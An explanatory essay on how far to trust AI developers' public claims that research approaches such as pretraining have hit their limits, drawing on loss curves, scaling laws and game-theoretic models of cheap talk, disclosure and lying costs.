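# When to believe an AI developer's claim that a research approach has hit its limits

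## What developers claim about research limits, and who is listening

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) choose among research approaches, such as building larger models, collecting better data or changing how a model trains. Sometimes a company's chief executive or one of its scientists makes a claim of limits, which is a public statement that an approach no longer yields enough to be worth pursuing. Outsiders can seldom check such a claim when it is made, because the relevant experiments ran on the company's own computers. The company also stands to gain or lose by what others believe. Deciding when to believe the claim takes some game theory, history of earlier research races and knowledge of how AI models work.

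In April 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the field was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would improve them in other ways. Meyer (2023), in Fortune, took him to mean that ever-bigger language models are not the future. The AI news site The Decoder reported more narrowly that Altman was talking about the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that he compared the race for more of them to chipmakers' race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s.

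A rival halfway through building a giant model had to decide whether to keep paying for it. An investor had to ask whether OpenAI's lead would survive if model size stopped mattering. A citizen uneasy about increasingly capable machines might have felt relieved, but had little reason to, since Altman had also said the models would keep getting better. None of them could see OpenAI's experiments, and Altman's statement was consistent with several quite different situations.

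### How developers build a model, and what loss measures

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Given part of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the field's other techniques mostly as ways of harnessing the intelligence this process produces.

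The reinforcement learning stage comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training rewards the outputs that score well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. (Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.)

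Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

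L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given 0.1 adds 2.30. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e to the power L. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

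The figure depends on the test text and on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Anyone who compares the two companies' curves directly will therefore think Anthropic is further ahead than it is.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to computing power, data and model size. In the best-known version, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and several co-authors, loss falls as a power law in each of those quantities. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the paper's plots. For computing power C, the loss is L = a × C^(−b). If b is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the computing power multiplies loss by about 0.89, a reduction of 11%, and the next 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Some versions add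 a constant floor for the part of any text that no predictor could foresee. A developer can therefore complain of steeply rising costs even when the scaling law holds exactly.

### What "hit its limits" can mean

On the strictest reading, a developer's claim that pretraining has hit its limits means that loss has stopped falling, or has begun to fall more slowly than the scaling law predicts, even though the developer keeps adding computing power, data and parameters. Loss measurements can show whether that is true. OpenAI published its measurements in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss had therefore not reached a floor in those earlier years, whatever was holding OpenAI back.

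Loss might also keep falling while the models become no more useful. It is an average over every token, including many that matter to nobody, and the formula doesn't determine how useful a given drop is to a programmer or a chemist. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their capability scores rose about half as fast as scores at the frontier of such models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). In both cases usefulness rose while loss stayed the same, which is the reverse of what a disappointed developer would report, but they show that a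 plateau in one measure does not entail a plateau in the other.

An approach can also reach a limit when it still brings gains but they cost too much. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, very large models became scarce partly because, for a time, training models to reason brought comparable improvements for a tiny fraction of the money. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". This kind of limit lasts only while there is a cheaper way to get similar gains.

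Data can run out too. In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that developers had already trained models of GPT-4's class on most of the readily available sources, so further scaling would need new ideas. But they warned against concluding that scaling was over, because nobody outside the companies knew which ideas, such as training on YouTube's actual videos, had been tried and had failed. Developers who have used up the available text may still gain from improving it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data, from broader collection as well as better filtering, made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models.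 Their runs were far smaller than a frontier company's, so the ratio may not carry over.

When a developer says an approach has hit its limits, it may only mean that its own attempt failed, and this is the case outsiders most easily mistake for a fundamental limit. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built its flagship models on the same pretrained base for 18 months, while Google, Anthropic and xAI all made significant gains by scaling up pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI tried to scale up, failed, and later fixed the problem. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, an OpenAI employee could have honestly said in 2025 that pretraining had stopped working, and a rival who assumed the same was true for everyone would have made an expensive mistake.

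AI as a whole keeps improving under all of these readings. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers turned to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, although one of its four measures showed no speedup.

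### What the developer knows, and who would act on the claim

Outsiders see released models, prices and whatever the company publishes. The developer also sees the loss values of its unreleased models, the training runs that failed and its engineers' guesses about why, the cost of each run, and the data it still has in reserve. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share their loss curves, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's curves showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

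Events in late 2026 gave some idea of the size of the gap. On 10 November, Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) relayed the conclusion of Stanford's long-running study of AI that scaling was hitting limits. Twelve days later, OpenAI released the loss data that showed the sevenfold acceleration. Anthropic followed in December with charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The November model scored markedly higher than Anthropic's best released model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that people tend to overestimate how much computation the company uses to train its models, and that most of those it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each.

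Narayanan and colleagues think that outsiders defer too much to this kind of knowledge. They argue that so many companies work close to the frontier that private information gives a lead of a few months at most, which is little help with a three-year forecast. The disclosures of 2026 do not really refute them. A developer knows its own present work far better than outsiders do, but it may be hardly better at predicting the future of the whole approach. It is therefore in a position to say that its last run was disappointing, but not that nobody can make the approach work.

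What a false belief would cost depends on who holds it. Rivals who believed a claim of limits would cut their spending on the approach and move their researchers to something else. If the claim is true, they save a fortune. If it is false, they leave the field to the company that made it. (A bold rival might draw the opposite lesson, that a competitor has stumbled and now is the time to press on.)

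Investors who believed such a claim would move money away from companies whose plans depend on ever larger training runs. The sums are large. Constantin reports that the chipmaker Nvidia drove over 15% of the gains in US shares in 2025. A speaker's incentives can also change with his job. Narayanan and colleagues observe that Ilya Sutskever had reason to talk up scaling while he was at OpenAI and it needed to raise money, and reason to talk about its limits once he headed a start-up with much less capital. Those incentives are grounds for discounting both statements, though he may well have believed both.

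Recruits have reason to listen to these claims because they are choosing where to spend years of their lives. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was at a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. He left his doctoral programme at Brown University and founded a company that works on "world models", systems meant to learn how physical space behaves. A persuasive claim of limits could lead many researchers to make similar moves, or keep them from joining a rival developer.

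Governments have written rules that use the computing power of a training run as a proxy for how dangerous the model is. If larger runs no longer produce more capable models, thresholds based on computing power become harder to defend, as Narayanan and colleagues say. A government might also conclude that AI has slowed down and that dealing with it can wait, which would follow only if no other approach were working. What members of the public expect of AI affects how hard they push their governments and which careers and schooling they choose. Most of them have no experimental results of their own and no adviser who has seen any.

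### Lies, selective truths, silence and mistakes

Suppose a developer's largest training run went badly, and its engineers traced the trouble to a software fault and fixed it. If the chief executive knows this and tells a conference that larger models no longer improve, that is a lie, meaning a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants others to believe. If the chief executive describes the bad run accurately but leaves out the repair, that is a selective truth, which misleads the audience without any false statement. Silence would mean publishing nothing about the run or the repair, leaving outsiders to draw conclusions from the absence of news. And if the engineers never found the fault, the chief executive might sincerely announce that the approach has reached its limits, and be mistaken.

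An audience can't tell a lie from an honest mistake when the claim is made, or even years later when somebody else makes the approach work. To call a wrong claim a lie, one has to show what the speaker knew when he made it. Honest error is a serious possibility because a training run can disappoint for many reasons. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts press reports from late 2024 that large runs had disappointed all three leading labs. Narayanan and colleagues accepted the reports that companies were holding back larger models, but listed explanations unrelated to a limit, such as training that failed to converge or trouble keeping a run going across several data centres.

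### How far a claim should move a listener

Altman's remark at MIT was cheap talk, because it cost nothing to make, bound nobody, and could not be checked by anyone in the hall. A costly signal is an expensive action that is worthwhile only for a sender whose message is true. Cancelling orders for new data centres would be one, if only a developer that had lost faith in larger models would do it. Castricato's departure is a weaker case, since a start-up can succeed whether or not language models are a dead end, and at best it reveals what he believed. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fake, such as a loss figure that outside examiners measure on text they choose. OpenAI's published curve only partly qualifies, because the test text came from the company's own code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement.

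Cheap talk can still carry information. How much it carries depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Write T for "the approach has run out". The listener starts with a prior, the probability of T before hearing anything, and ends with a posterior:

P(T | claim) = P(claim | T) × P(T) / [P(claim | T) × P(T) + P(claim | not T) × P(not T)]

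Suppose a listener starts with a 30% probability that an approach has hit its limit, and the developer announces a limit 90% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there is none. In 1,000 such cases, the developer would announce a limit for 270 of the 300 approaches that have run out and 420 of the 700 that still work. Of those 690 announcements, 270 would be correct, so hearing the claim should raise the listener's probability from 30% to about 39%.

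If the developer spoke 90% of the time whether or not the approach had hit its limits, the listener would learn nothing and the probability would stay at 30%. Game theorists call such uninformative speech babbling. If the developer spoke in only 5% of the cases where the approach still worked, the same claim would raise the probability to about 89%. In the original example, silence is more informative than speech. Only 30 of the 310 silent cases are real limits, so silence should lower the probability from 30% to about 10%.

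The 60% covers every way a developer could come to announce a limit that doesn't exist, including lies, good-faith mistakes, and accurate accounts of one company's failure that listeners take to mean the approach itself has hit its limits. The developer's motive doesn't affect the listener's arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for remedies, since a penalty that deters lying will do little to prevent sincere mistakes.

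Two listeners can also rightly draw different conclusions from the same claim. A rival whose own large runs are still improving results might start with a 10% prior that the approach has hit its limits. The announcement would raise that to about 14%, which is little reason to stop. An investor or a citizen without such runs has to start from a vaguer estimate. Nobody publishes the 90% and the 60% either, so each listener has to estimate them from what the developer would gain by making the claim if it were true and if it were false.

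## Game theory of claims that cost nothing to make

A listener who knows what a developer wants can sometimes work out how often it would announce a limit that doesn't exist, because the developer chooses its words based on how it expects the listener to react, and the listener knows this. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for speaking and one for reacting, where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

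The standard model is that of Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a fact, and a receiver who doesn't know it takes an action that matters to both of them. In every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Nearly forty years later Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect steps in the proof and supplied a correct version. The theorem itself stands.)

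### A developer that wants its rival to invest a little less

Let the promise of a research approach be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows θ. Its rival doesn't, and would like to invest an amount a equal to θ, since investing more wastes money and investing less misses an opportunity. The developer wants the rival to invest 0.1 less than that. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual investment and the one it wants:

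rival's loss = (a − θ)²

developer's loss = (a − θ + 0.1)²

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) apply the same set-up to a manager who favors empire-building and so wants shareholders to invest more than the firm's fundamentals justify. A developer that wants a rival to invest less has the opposite incentive.

The developer can't credibly state an exact figure in this game. If the rival believed exact figures, a developer with θ = 0.8 would say 0.7. The rival would learn to add 0.1 back, so the developer would say 0.6, and so on down. Talk may still be informative, because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, a claim can be meaningful without being precise. If the rival only ever draws one of a few coarse conclusions, the available understatements may be too large to tempt the developer.

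So try two messages, "limited" and "promising", and suppose that the developer says "limited" whenever θ is below some cut-off c. A rival who hears "limited" knows only that θ lies between 0 and c, and invests the average, c/2. A rival who hears "promising" invests (1 + c)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off has to be indifferent between the two messages, or else developers just to one side of it would switch. That developer wants an investment of c − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two investments on offer:

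c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.7, and the rival invests 0.35 if the developer says "limited" and 0.85 if it says "promising". For example, a developer with θ = 0.65 wants an investment of 0.55, which is 0.2 away from 0.35 and 0.3 away from 0.85, so it says "limited". A developer with θ = 0.75 wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "promising".

A third message is impossible here. The same indifference condition, applied at every cut-off, makes each interval shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. For three such intervals to add up to 1, their lengths from lowest to highest would have to be 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and a length cannot be negative. In general, an equilibrium with N messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

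When the bias, b, reaches 0.25, the cut-off of 0.5 + 2b rises to 1, and developers can no longer credibly send even two different messages. A developer with the best possible approach, θ = 1, wants its rival to invest 0.75. A rival who has learned nothing invests 0.5 and one who knows the truth invests 1, so both are 0.25 away from what the developer wants. With any larger bias, this developer prefers an ignorant rival to a well-informed one. Every other developer has even less reason to say "promising", so the rival learns nothing from any of them.

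At a bias of 0.1, the coarse talk cuts the rival's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the developer's from 0.093 to 0.041. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. The developer's average loss would fall further, to 0.010, if it could commit in advance to telling the exact truth. It can't, because once it knows θ it has a reason to distort its report.

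These intervals give the two likelihoods needed for Bayes' rule. If an approach counts as having run out when its promise, θ, is below 0.3, the prior is 30%. All developers with such an approach say "limited", but so do 57% of the others, whose approaches fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Hearing "limited" therefore raises the listener's probability that the approach has run out from 30% to 43%. A developer with a reason to talk an approach down gives listeners more precise information by calling it "promising", which places θ between 0.7 and 1, than by calling it "limited", which places θ anywhere below 0.7.

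No one is fooled in this equilibrium. A developer with θ = 0.65 calls a fairly good approach "limited", but its rival knows the word can cover approaches that good and reacts accordingly. The rival can do this only if it knows the size of the bias. An outsider who thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 will treat an uninformative statement as mildly informative.

Central banks face a version of the same problem. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) describe how the economist Jeremy Stein adapted the model to the US Federal Reserve. In his version, the Fed's announcements about future policy are credible in equilibrium but never completely precise.

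### Why talk can always fail

Babbling is also an equilibrium of this game, as it is of every cheap-talk game. If the rival ignores the developer's claims, the developer has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the rival is right to ignore them. The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether the two will end up in this equilibrium or the one with the 0.7 cut-off.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They imagine Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap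 Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives a more formal reason to expect the informative outcome. It adds a second channel on which misreporting carries a penalty, and even a small penalty favours the informative equilibrium over babbling.

Neither argument helps when the speaker wants the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is. If the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it even when she can't do it, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing. A chief executive who always wants more investment is in the same position.

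### When each developer wants the opposite of the truth believed

In the example with the 0.7 cut-off, the developer and its rival disagreed about how much to invest but agreed that a better approach deserved more. That agreement might hold where a rival's work benefits the developer, for example through published results or cheaper suppliers, but it may well not hold in a race. There, a developer wants its rivals to give up on a promising approach and to keep working on a dead end, which leaves them less time for something better. It therefore has a reason to mislead them in both cases, and if rivals are the only audience, they can learn nothing from its claims.

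No two statements can lead the rival to invest different amounts. Suppose two did. Every developer with a promising approach would choose the statement that leads to the smaller investment, and every developer with a dead end would choose the other. The rival would then know that the first statement comes only from developers with a promising approach and would respond to it with the larger investment, which contradicts the assumption. Reading claims backwards doesn't help either, since developers would notice and reverse their words again.

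Farrell and Rabin mention in a footnote that Sally might want the easy job if she is able, because she likes to goof off, and the demanding one if she isn't, because she likes the salary. She would then want the employer to believe the opposite of the truth, instead of wanting the same job whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing from her claim in either case.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a result that extends beyond two kinds of developer to any zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such a game, every equilibrium is worth the same to each side as babbling. The result doesn't extend to players who rank the outcomes in opposite order but whose gains and losses don't cancel out. AI developers are not in a zero-sum game, because both may lose from an accident or a collapse in investment. If there are many degrees of promise, or several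 approaches to talk about, their claims might convey some information.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) provides another counterexample, this one from diplomacy. It models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Even an adversary's cheap talk can then change beliefs about its intentions, plausibly because hostile words can provoke a reaction that harms the speaker. A developer that talks up its approach might likewise provoke rivals to poach its staff or buy up the chips it needs, and that risk would discourage it from doing so falsely. But Trager's states are talking about what they intend to do, whereas a claim of limits concerns what experiments have found.

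### What changes when investors are listening

When a developer says publicly that an approach has hit its limits, investors and rivals hear it at the same time. Farrell and Gibbons built the simplest model of a sender addressing two audiences together. The sender knows which of two states holds, each audience chooses between two actions, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each audience. If the sender would not gain by lying in either state when both audiences believe him, then they are justified in believing him and honesty is an equilibrium.

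Their example is a firm that addresses the capital market and a possible competitor at once. The table assigns numbers to the same situation for an AI developer, showing what it gains by saying "promising" instead of "exhausted" if everyone believes it.

| The approach is really | From investors | From rivals | Total | Total with a lying cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | +7 | −5 | +2 | +6 |
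| Exhausted | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

If a developer's approach is promising, saying so gains it 7 from extra investment and loses it 5 to rivals who copy the approach. If the approach is exhausted, calling it "promising" gains the developer only 1 from investors, perhaps because they will soon see poor results, and 2 from what its rivals waste. Both totals are positive, so both developers say "promising". Listeners who understand this ignore the word, and then neither developer gets the gains in the table.

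Now suppose that lying, for whatever reason, lowers the developer's payoff by 4. The exhausted developer's gain of 3 from lying becomes a loss of 1, so it admits the truth. The promising developer was already telling the truth and now has more reason to, because falsely saying "exhausted" would also lower its payoff by 4. Any reduction greater than 3 would make a claim of limits fully believable, but only among developers that know the true state of their own research.

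Small changes in the gains greatly change what anyone can learn. The next table leaves out the penalty for lying and varies the other numbers. Each entry is the effect of investors plus the effect of rivals.

| Situation | Promising developer's gain from saying "promising" | Exhausted developer's gain from saying "promising" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 7 − 5 = +2 | 1 + 2 = +3 | Both say "promising" |
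| The exhausted developer also wants rivals to leave | 7 − 5 = +2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Both tell the truth |
| The exhausted developer wants investors to fund something else | 7 − 5 = +2 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Both tell the truth |
| The promising developer needs investors less | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 + 2 = +3 | Each would lie, so babbling |
| The promising developer needs investors less, and the exhausted one wants them to fund something else | 4 − 5 = −1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Both say "exhausted" |

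In the second row, the developer would lie to either audience alone, always telling investors that the approach is promising and rivals that it is exhausted. In public, a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, and here that keeps it honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest it may explain why a company can be believed when bond-rating agencies and a trade union are both listening, since it wants the agencies to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor.

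That discipline fails when a developer has reached a dead end and wants rivals to waste money on it, because the developer then has the same reason to call the approach "promising" to both audiences and no incentive to say otherwise. Whether a public claim deserves belief can therefore depend on whether a developer at a dead end gains more when its rivals follow it or when they leave and stop competing for chips and staff.

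In the third row, the exhausted developer would be honest with investors in private, because it wants their money for a different approach. Its rivals learn the truth too, since the developer can't address one audience without the other. In the last row, the presence of rivals prevents that honesty, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Both developers say "exhausted", so a public claim of limits gives listeners no information, however sincere it sounds. A start-up that can't afford large training runs could make a similarly uninformative claim if it wants investors to believe that large runs are no longer worthwhile, whether or not that's true.

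When subversion is a risk, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell the truth privately to the audience it has reason to be honest with, and to tell the other nothing useful. An investor in a confidential meeting could then learn much more than a rival or a citizen reading the company's interviews. But the investor's reaction must also stay private, because a rival who sees the developer raise an enormous sum can guess what the investors heard.

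Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) analyse this leak in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*. A company with private information chooses how to finance itself, and both the capital market and a competitor see the contract. The competitor reacts to what it infers, so the company's profits depend on how much the contract reveals. Their main result is that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximise the company's expected gross profits, averaged over what it might know. So if a developer would earn more on average when its rivals are uninformed, outsiders shouldn't expect its financing terms to reveal much about the state of its research. A financing contract is a commitment rather than cheap talk, but the presence of a rival affects both.

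Even when a developer could be honest in public, it may prefer to reveal nothing. In the second row of the table, if investors would fund the approach and rivals would stay away from it without any news, the promising developer gets 2 by telling the truth and 7 by revealing nothing. The exhausted one gets 0 by telling the truth and 1 by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons show that both types of developer can prefer to reveal nothing only when the two audiences would act on opposite assumptions without any news. In that case, they expect a sender to avoid public statements, though he may be willing to make meaningless ones in private.

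### Reputation, and when to spend it

All of these models leave out future interactions. A developer that lies now may not be believed later, and people who trust a company's statements usually have something like this in mind. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) lists reliable past behaviour, extended conversation, reputation and repeated interaction as the main sources of credibility identified in earlier research.

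Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains how the first of these works. A listener doesn't know the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even a speaker with hostile motives therefore has a reason to be honest for a while, because a good reputation will be more valuable later. Sobel also identifies the situations in which the speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation.

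In a simplified model, each honest statement earns the developer 1, and after each there is a 90% chance of another occasion to speak. A reputation for honesty is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A lie earns some amount once and ends the developer's credibility for good, so the developer stays honest as long as no single lie is worth more than 10. If one statement could send every rival down the wrong path for two years, and so be worth 50, the developer gains more by lying. If the chance of another occasion falls to 50%, the reputation is worth only 2, and any lie worth more than that is to the developer's advantage.

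If a company expects a lead in AI to be decisive, its long record of accurate claims about prices or release dates gives little protection against a false claim about frontier research. The statement that secures the lead is worth more to the company than all its later statements together, and there may be no comparable occasion afterwards, so a patient liar would build the same record as an honest company. Listeners can limit their exposure by relying on a speaker for small matters first, but that also assumes the large matter resembles the small ones.

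Sobel's mechanism also depends on listeners finding out whether past statements were accurate. They can quickly check a claim about a release date, but a false claim of limits may not be disproved for years, and even then listeners can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Punishing every false claim would also punish companies that reported a failure in good faith, while forgiving all errors would remove the penalty for lying.

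### When lying has a price

Unlike a loss of reputation, a lying cost falls on the speaker even if there is never another conversation. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, names three sources: penalties if an audit exposes the lie, the effort of falsifying evidence, and plain aversion to lying. He adds this cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and assumes it grows faster than the size of the lie, so one large misstatement costs more than two that are each half its size.

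In his model, senders want to look better than they are, and nearly all of them exaggerate, even though exaggeration is costly and the receiver sees through it. A developer that wants rivals to invest less would instead understate its approach's promise. It can't safely stop, because its rival expects understatement and corrects for it, so the true figure would make the approach look more promising than it is. Nobody can claim less than no promise at all, so developers with the weakest approaches all make the same statement, "exhausted", and the rival can't tell them apart.

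With promise spread evenly from 0 to 1 and squared losses as before, Kartik finds that talk conveys something whenever the bias is smaller than k + 0.25. The number k is the cost of misstating promise by a given amount, relative to the loss from an investment that misses by the same amount. Take a bias of 0.3, at which pure cheap talk conveys nothing and the rival invests 0.5 whatever it hears. Solving Kartik's equations, turned round for a sender who understates, gives these results:

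| Lying cost k | Who says "exhausted" | Rival's investment on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The word carries no information | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Everyone with promise below about 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Everyone with promise below about 0.15 | 0.08 |

At k = 3, most of the developers above 0.15 understate by about 0.1 and the rival adds it back, so it learns the truth about nearly all of them. A claim of limits is then strong evidence, whereas at k = 0.3 it is weak evidence. The wording is the same in both cases, so a listener deciding how much weight to give the claim has to estimate how much the speaker would lose by making a false statement.

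A developer can avoid much of this cost by being vague. Kartik extends the model to statements such as "promise lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6", and assumes that they carry no such cost as long as the truth lies within the range. The rival protects itself by acting as if the truth were the value in that range that the speaker would least like to reveal, here 0.6. "Pretraining has hit its limits" is similarly vague because it can mean many things. A rival who follows Kartik's rule would assume the narrowest meaning, a single failed run, until the developer says something more definite.

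To keep deterring lies, the cost of lying must rise with the gains. In the table of gains from investors and rivals, a lying cost of 4 was enough to deter a lie worth 3. If all the gains were ten times larger, as they might be when companies compete for the lead in AI, the same lie would be worth 30, and a fixed fine or an executive's discomfort would no longer deter it. A company can also get around a person's aversion to lying by choosing a spokesman who minds lying less, or by telling the spokesman only what it wants repeated. Legal penalties can grow with the harm done, but how often they apply to statements about research is a legal question outside game theory.

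Kartik's model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, but a developer may not. Suppose 30% of approaches have run out, every developer is honest, and each judges its own approach correctly 80% of the time. Of 1,000 developers, 240 would correctly report that their approach has run out and 140 would report it wrongly. The claim would raise the listener's probability that an approach has run out from 30% to 63%. Deterring lies couldn't raise it further, because the developers are already honest. More careful experiments could, and a penalty for lying would help if it made developers check their results before speaking.

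### Lies told to people who may believe them

Some listeners take claims at face value, and even a small chance of meeting one changes what a speaker says. If a developer's bias is small, that chance discourages it from exaggerating. A developer that wants rivals to invest 0.1 less than an approach deserves would want them to invest 0.7 in an approach with promise 0.8. If it called that approach "exhausted", a credulous rival would invest nothing. Kartik shows that a chance q of facing such a listener has the same effect as a penalty for lying of q/(1 − q), so a one-in-five chance acts like a penalty of 0.25. The developer is then most comfortable with a mild understatement rather than the exact truth. The restraint disappears when the bias is so large that the developer would always like rivals to hold the most extreme belief.

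Under the double incentive, outright lying is worthwhile if rivals are credulous. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, observes that lies to competitors and enemies matter a great deal in practice but are hard to explain with standard game theory, which assumes that listeners have rational expectations. In a babbling equilibrium, listeners ignore the message, so a lie achieves nothing. Crawford therefore allows for players whose rationality is limited.

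The effect is easiest to see with a rival that either invests or quits. Suppose first that more than half of rivals are credulous. Developers with promising approaches say "exhausted" so that credulous rivals quit, and those with dead ends say "promising" so that credulous rivals invest. A sophisticated rival can learn the truth by assuming the opposite of every claim, but developers still lie because they care more about fooling the majority.

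If only one rival in five is credulous, a developer can't keep lying every time. The other four would read its claims backwards, so it would do better to mislead them by telling the truth. Lying and telling the truth work equally well for the developer when sophisticated rivals invest 25 percentage points more often after hearing "exhausted" than after hearing "promising". They are right to do so, because in this equilibrium a claim of limits is slight evidence that the approach still works. But the evidence is weak enough that some of them quit an approach that would have worked. A few credulous rivals are therefore enough to let a developer mislead sophisticated rivals some of the time.

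The calculation works only if everyone knows roughly how many listeners are credulous, and companies facing each other over an unprecedented decision can't have learned that from experience. Crawford also says that his model concerns lies about intentions rather than private information, so it covers "we will stop training larger models" more directly than "larger models no longer improve". Rivals with their own laboratories are probably the hardest to fool, because they can repeat part of the experiment and have staff whose job is to question a competitor's motives for disclosing such things. Citizens and small investors have neither advantage, so if a developer's false claim of limits misleads anyone, it is likely to mislead them first.

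## Game theory of proof, silence and rivalry in research

Sometimes a developer can support its claim with results that it could not fake. If it shows nothing, listeners have to work out what that means.

### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose investors want to know the promise of an approach, θ, which as before lies between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. Each developer can prove its exact figure, investors know this, and each wants investors to think its figure is high. If every developer kept quiet, investors would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing its evidence. Once those developers publish, the silent ones average only 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only developers whose approaches have no promise at all have no reason to publish.

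Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom applied it to a salesman whose customers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

Unravelling can work in the opposite direction when the audience is rivals. A developer that always wants rivals to invest less would publish its worst results, and rivals would take a refusal to publish as a sign that the approach works. If its chief executive announced that larger models had stopped improving but withheld loss curves that could settle the question, rivals would have good reason to doubt the claim.

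Disclosure does not unravel if the developer wants rivals to believe the opposite of the truth. Proof that an approach is promising would keep rivals working on it, and proof that it is a dead end would free them to try something better. The developer therefore publishes nothing in either case, and its silence doesn't change rivals' prior beliefs.

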